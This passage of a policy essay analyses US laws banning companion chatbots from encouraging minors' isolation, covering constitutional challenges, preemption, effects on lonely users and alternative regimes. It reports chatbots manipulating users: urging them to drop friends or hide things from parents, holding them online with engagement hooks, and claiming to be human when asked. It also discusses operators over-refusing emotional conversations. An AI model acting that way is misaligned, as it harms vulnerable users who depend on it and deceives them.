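NetChoice (2026) makes this argument from history in its complaint against a Nebraska law on minors' use of social media, noting that critics once accused books, rock music and video games of endangering minors too. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot that knows a child's name and answers her complaint about her mother, because it can try to talk her out of a particular conversation that evening, which a video game doesn't do. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result in *Brown*, warned his colleagues against assuming that new technology is just like older media.

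States will prefer to cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court applied a test more lenient than strict scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The Court reasoned that states may keep children from material that is obscene for them, and that adults have no right to avoid proving their age to get it. The ruling helps states defend the parts of these laws on sexual content, but it doesn't directly justify the ban on isolating messages, because advice to avoid a friend isn't obscene.

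The question of age checks matters most in New York, where an operator must check an adult's age before offering many ordinary features, such as a fictional human character or answers framed as personal opinions. The age checks in *Paxton* were for access to pornography, not for features like these.

Lower courts disagree about how broadly *Paxton* applies. NetChoice says it has won orders blocking age-verification laws in Arkansas, Mississippi and Louisiana. But in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, of the technology blog Techdirt, see that decision as a sign that courts are extending *Paxton* beyond pornography. If other appeals courts follow, New York's age checks are much more likely to survive a court challenge.

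A more recent case may weaken the states' position. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned a therapist's challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. That ban also restricts what someone may say to a child in a supportive conversation. In a suit against Minnesota, NetChoice (2026) quotes the Court's statement that no official "may command our tongues or silence our voices". A state would have to explain why a chatbot deserves less protection than a therapist, and the obvious answer is that a therapist is a person with views to express.

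### Vagueness

A law can also be unconstitutional if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Courts are stricter about this when a law restricts speech, because people who are afraid of breaking it will avoid lawful speech too.

Before the bill became law, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that compliance would be a "guessing game" because the bill didn't define terms such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". The foundation wanted lawmakers to regulate testable features instead, such as whether the chatbot discloses that it isn't human.

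The objection that the law is too vague has some force for praise, since people can disagree about whether "that's a brilliant essay" is excessive. The same law also forbids encouraging a minor to withhold information from her parents, which is much more definite. Encouraging isolation falls somewhere between the two, because "drop your friends" clearly counts but it is unclear whether "I'm glad you're here" does. Courts don't usually strike down a law just because some cases are hard to decide.

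The foundation also proposed a defence for operators that disclose that the chatbot is AI, keep it from claiming to be human, and refer suicidal users for help. These steps are easy to test, but none of them addresses isolation. An operator could take all three even if its chatbot told a girl every night that her friends were jealous of her.

Detailed rules answer the objection better. In July, NetChoice asked Colorado for objective indicators of dependence, such as outputs that discourage real relationships, claim exclusivity or penalise a user for leaving. The state's draft rules, published in August, list very similar behaviours. A company would have trouble persuading a judge that it couldn't understand a list so close to the one its own trade association proposed. New York's attorney general could reduce the risk there by issuing similar examples.

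### Immunity for online platforms

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. If a teenager writes something cruel on a social network, her victim generally can't sue the network over it.

Section 230 covers information provided by "another" source, so it probably doesn't protect a chatbot's replies, which come from the operator's own system. An operator could argue that the model draws on text other people wrote and responds to the user's prompts. That argument is stronger for a site like Character.AI, where a user may have written the "possessive boyfriend" persona. But Section 230 doesn't protect a company that helps develop the harmful content, and the company's model still generates each jealous message.

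Operators would also find it awkward to combine the Section 230 defence with their First Amendment one. FIRE's First Amendment argument is strongest if the output is the developer's own expression, while Section 230 applies only if the output is someone else's. Lawyers may argue both in the alternative, but a judge who accepts one has a good reason to reject the other.

Courts have become more willing to allow claims about design, even against social media companies. In February 2026, a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 didn't protect TikTok from the state's claims about addictive features (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). If that reasoning holds for an app that shows other people's videos, it should hold more easily for a chatbot that writes its own messages.

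### Federal law and challenges to the state laws

Congress could override all of these laws, but so far it hasn't. According to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in late October 2026. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws can't repeal them. To block them, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation based on one, or a court ruling.

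Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that six months after the order, states were increasingly doing what it warned against, while Congress had stalled. That same month, the White House and Congress were discussing a deal to limit some state AI laws in return for child safety legislation, but Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that they had no agreement or bill text. Such a deal could weaken the duty not to encourage isolation if the federal protections covered only sexual content and self-harm. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would instead give people harmed by chatbots a new right to sue developers.

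The administration has also opposed other state laws. In July it proposed a measure directed at state AI laws, and Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the measure specifically mentioned a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. In August the Justice Department supported xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)). Neither concerned companion chatbots, and the December order made an exception for child safety. But the Minnesota case suggests that the federal government will sometimes oppose a state law even when its purpose is to protect people.

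No lawsuit against the 2026 companion chatbot laws seems to have become public by early December. Trade groups could still sue before New York's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January, since they often ask courts to block laws before enforcement. To challenge a whole law, they would have to address the full range of its applications, as the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). New York's list includes child sexual abuse material, which the state can certainly ban, so a challenger might do better to attack the provisions on opinions, characters and flattery one at a time.

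A suit over another New York law could affect the state's chatbot law first. In November NetChoice sued on First Amendment grounds to block the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive social media feeds (Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). The chatbot bill as introduced relied on the age-checking methods permitted under that act. If a court rejects those methods, New York may have to find another way for operators to verify that users are adults, even if nobody challenges the ban on encouraging isolation.

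## Could the duty harm the people it is meant to protect?

These laws could leave some lonely people worse off, even if courts uphold them. Most of that risk comes from provisions that accompany the ban on encouraging isolation, such as limits on memory and emotional questions.

A housebound man of seventy in New York might talk to a companion chatbot every evening and have nobody else. If the operator hasn't checked his age by 1 January 2027, it has to treat him as a minor. The chatbot is then no longer allowed to recall what he told it about his late wife, ask unprompted how he is feeling, or say that it is fond of him. He can prove his age to a company he may not trust, put up with the colder version, talk to nobody, or find an app that doesn't comply with the law, but none of these options gives him a friend.

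### Colder chatbots

Operators have a reason to be too cautious, because the law penalises only one kind of mistake. In New York, an operator can face a civil penalty for encouraging a minor to self-isolate, but not for refusing to discuss loneliness. Detection is also imperfect. Most flagged conversations would be false alarms, so an operator that changed the subject each time would mostly turn away people whose conversations were fine.

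The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that companies facing vague duties may make it harder for minors, and possibly everyone, to get help with subjects such as suicide and eating disorders.

ChatGPT had already changed in this direction before any state banned encouraging isolation. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Some users objected that such interventions made ChatGPT more rigid.

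The best evidence on whether a colder chatbot hurts people is fairly reassuring. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, adults who talked to formal, distant versions of a chatbot for a month had about the same social health as those who talked to warm ones. But an average across ordinary British adults is weak evidence about the few who have nobody else. De Freitas writes that chatbot companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress.

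Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. A chatbot's refusal helps a housebound man if it leads him to ring his brother, but if he has no brother to ring, it only takes away a conversation.

The ban on isolating output doesn't require this coldness. A chatbot can tell him that his evenings sound lonely, listen to a story about his wife, and mention that her sister might like to hear it too. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, similarly recommends warm replies, honesty about being a machine, and no jealousy or neediness when the user leaves.

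Regulators could also remove the incentive to make chatbots cold by having operators measure coldness. An operator that tests its chatbot on simulated lonely users could report how often the chatbot refuses to talk or offers only a hotline number, alongside how often it encourages isolation. An operator that reduced one failure by increasing the other would then have to report both changes.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

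Several states require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine. In February 2026, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* arguing that these reminders may be useless or harmful. The paper draws on earlier research about relationships with chatbots and doesn't report a trial of reminders, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

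Their best-supported point, which also applies to China's notices, is that attached users are told something they already know. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions, likewise found that these conversations mattered emotionally to people even though they knew the conversations were artificial.

The researchers also suggest that reminders could deepen attachment. In an interview with Higley (2026), *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, Campos-Castillo explains that people confide in a chatbot partly because they believe a machine won't judge them, and that confiding strengthens attachment. But this is hard to reconcile with the first point, because if users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it.

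The claim that reminders cause distress is more plausible, since being reminded of something we already know can hurt. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues collected, one user told a chatbot, after it had advised her about possibly losing her boyfriend, that it made her sad to have only an AI to rely on. A reminder at that moment would have been cruel, though her sadness seems to have come from having nobody else and not from a reminder.

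The most serious version of the argument is that a reminder could lead a suicidal user to think of dying as a way to join the chatbot. Campos-Castillo points out that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message, though the message is not evidence that reminders cause the wish.

Researchers disagree about when reminders are appropriate. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* suggests that companion chatbots may need to give them during emotionally charged exchanges, which is when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think they may do the most harm. Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment that randomly assigns adult volunteers to get reminders at quiet moments, at emotional moments or not at all, then measures their distress that evening and their attachment to the chatbot a month later.

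A chatbot should at least answer honestly when someone asks whether it is human. Phillips reports in *The Ticker Tape* that two characters on Character.AI claimed to be human when asked in November 2026. Correcting that doesn't require interrupting users. A legislature could also drop the requirement for timed reminders and keep the ban on encouraging isolation, because neither depends on the other.

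### Grief after a sudden change

The best evidence that a well-meant rule can hurt users comes from Replika. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexually inappropriate content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide, and chatbot companions that had flirted with their users now told them, "let's change the subject".

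De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in the weeks before and after the change. The share that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so part of the increase may reflect upset users posting more than contented ones. But the researchers also read 100 posts about serious mental health effects, and in 32 of them the user blamed changes in Replika.

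They then asked 320 people who used companion apps to imagine an update. On a 100-point scale of mourning, those who imagined their companion staying the same averaged 8, and those who imagined it turning cold averaged 51. With the option to go back to the old version, the second average fell to 39. Replika gave longer-standing users that option after seven weeks. An operator couldn't offer it if the law forbade what the old version did.

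People grieve for general assistants too. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found that 27% of 1,482 protest posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-4o's replacement was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". In Wu's larger collection, 37% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o cited trust and emotional continuity, the most common reason.

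These posts came from 381 and 6,270 accounts respectively, all using the campaign's hashtag, so they can't be used to estimate how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users grieved. They also don't establish that the newer models were unkind. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of the models, rejects that explanation in its title. If it is right, people can grieve the loss of a familiar manner even when the new one is just as caring.

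Ordinary updates also upset users. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023) reports that Replika users described "post-update blues" that lasted from a few hours to a couple of months. The new laws would add to the disruptions that companies already cause for their own reasons.

Users' grief is also a poor reason to leave a product unchanged. People mourn a chatbot because they have become attached to it, so a rule against upsetting them would most protect the products that create the strongest dependence. Attachment may form quickly. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that volunteers who are given a companion chatbot for a study may grieve when the study ends. If attachment does form quickly, delaying a necessary change will hurt more people, because more users will have become attached by then.

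It makes more sense to keep the change small. De Freitas and colleagues found that people thought a companion's identity changed more when it lost intimacy or warmth than when it changed superficially, such as by losing its facial expressions. A companion that stops saying "your friends don't deserve you", but keeps its name, its jokes and its memory of the user's garden, should still feel like the same companion, though nobody seems to have tested this. Removing its memory or its affection would be much closer to what happened at Replika.

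### Worse apps and age checks

Minors who dislike the new restrictions may move to apps that don't apply them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) argues that children often get around bans, and that they can evade time limits by opening extra accounts or borrowing a friend's. It doesn't estimate how many end up on more dangerous apps.

Even a small number could matter. Suppose that a law reduces the share of minors' conversations containing isolating output from 0.4% to 0.1% on the apps that obey it, but that the share is 4% on those that don't. If a fraction *x* of conversations moves to the worse apps, the new overall share is

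0.1% × (1 − *x*) + 4% × *x*.

This is higher than the original 0.4% once *x* exceeds about 7.7%, so under these made-up but not absurd numbers, the law would backfire if more than about one conversation in thirteen moved.

However, few teenagers would leave an app because it stopped criticising their friends. They are more likely to leave because it locks them out after an hour or refuses to play a boyfriend. To find out how many do, researchers could talk to teenagers who lost access to Character.AI's open-ended chats in November 2025 and ask what they use now.

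The broader provisions are also the main reason for age checks. Checking identity documents requires adults to give up their anonymity, and ITIF points out that not all adults have such documents. The records may also pass to another company. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package including Character.AI's app and its users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring those histories without asking users again. Such a sale would be more dangerous if the histories were linked to proof of identity.

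An operator could avoid age checks for the ban on isolating output by applying it to everyone, because adults lose very little when a chatbot stops urging them to drop their friends. They would lose much more if the chatbot couldn't store information from their past conversations, so a law that restricts memory for minors gives operators a reason to find out which users are adults.

### What critics and campaigners would do instead

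The table compares how the main alternatives would handle the reply that discouraged the fifteen-year-old from telling her mother about a quarrel.

| Approach | Effect on that reply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on isolating output | Forbids it | Operators may become too cautious |
| Parental controls | None, unless a parent has limited or blocked the chatbot | Depends on attentive and safe parents |
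| Disclosure | None, since she would only learn that a machine wrote it | May distress isolated users |
| Barring minors | Prevents it if the age check works | Also prevents helpful conversations |
| Duty of care | Forbids it if the operator should have foreseen and prevented harm | Hard to know in advance what it requires |
| Duty of loyalty | Probably forbids it, since it serves the operator and not her | Someone must decide what her interests are |

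ITIF prefers parental controls and a "child flag" that a parent sets once on a device and that apps then check. Adults would not have to prove their age, and families could make different choices. But parents can't respond to risky conversations they don't know about, and in one test that Brinsa describes, two of four linked parent accounts got no warning while researchers had deliberately high-risk conversations with ChatGPT. Controls also give the most power to a parent, who may be the person endangering the child. ITIF acknowledges this problem when it objects to collecting children's chat logs.

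The GUARD Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require chatbots to verify users' ages, and ITIF describes it as banning AI companions for people under 18. A committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in May 2026. Barring minors would protect a girl whose companion turns her against her mother, but it would also take a companion away from a girl who uses it to work out what to say to her mother. A ban would also raise the risk of driving teenagers to worse apps more than any other option here.

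Supporters of a duty of care want operators to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, whether or not it appears on a list. Nonnecke (2026) argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that without such a duty, parents have to respond to each new way a chatbot manipulates their child. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) also favours a legal duty over companies' voluntary promises. Like the general duty that California's legislators dropped, a duty of care could cover a user's slow drift into isolation. ITIF objects that "harm" is too vague and would lead to expensive lawsuits. The risk of such lawsuits would also make operators cautious.

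Under a duty of loyalty, the test is instead whether the operator put its own interests ahead of the user's. Lawyers and trustees already owe such a duty to the people they act for. Suppose a companion chatbot says "I want to say one more thing" to keep a user online for another ninety seconds. It is hard to call that a foreseeable injury, but it is plainly disloyal if its only purpose is to raise usage figures. The duty is harder to apply when the user's wishes and interests differ. The housebound man may want his companion to talk about football all evening, but a judge might think a loyal companion would suggest the local lunch club.

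A narrow ban seems the best place to start because it would do the least damage if its supporters are wrong about the harm. A duty of care could supplement it for the largest operators, which have the data to notice when users are becoming isolated and the staff to respond.

### Whether the duty should cover adults

The campaigners' model law, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), covers adults only in part. It would give users of all ages privacy protections and hourly notices that the chatbot isn't human. Operators would also have to assess the risk of emotional dependence and publish information about it every quarter. But if a feature creates an unreasonable risk of dependence, they would have to disable it for minors but not for adults. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal People-First Chatbot Act in July 2026 (Office of Congresswoman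 Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans' Privacy*, 2026).

The model bill counts people as dependent if they rely on a chatbot as "a primary source of emotional support or social connection". That would include the housebound man even if he were content. The definition is useful for deciding whom to study, but the fact that he meets it would be a bad reason to take his chatbot away.

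Adults have a strong claim to choose relationships with chatbots. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote in the protests that Lai studied. Some users value these relationships very highly. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 members of Replika forums. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. Forum members are probably more devoted than most users, but their preferences still count.

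There is evidence of dependence in adults, but it is modest. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the gap in reliance between people who discussed emotional matters and those who discussed politics grew from 7 points to 10 over four weeks. But De Freitas describes a trial in which word games, which few people would ban for adults, were more habit-forming than an AI companion four weeks after the study ended.

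People who choose a companion chatbot haven't agreed to let it turn them against, say, a brother. A rule against that leaves their relationship with the chatbot intact and protects their other choices. Adults may need this protection at particular times. In The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026), Campos-Castillo says that people are especially vulnerable when they lose their usual support, for example when they retire and no longer see their colleagues.

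The duty should cover adults, but in a narrower form than for minors. It could forbid a chatbot from urging someone to cut off friends or family, inventing reasons to distrust them, or obstructing a user who wants to leave. It should allow a chatbot to support someone who is leaving a violent partner, and to provide a jealous character in a story when an adult asks for one. Romance, warmth, long memory and advice to keep a conversation private should stay legal.

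This version of the duty would still restrict speech, and courts give adults more freedom than children to choose what they hear. The parts on invented claims and on obstructing users who try to say goodbye would be the easiest to defend, because they target deception and pressure. A general ban on advising an adult to see less of someone would be the hardest to defend, because that is sometimes good advice.
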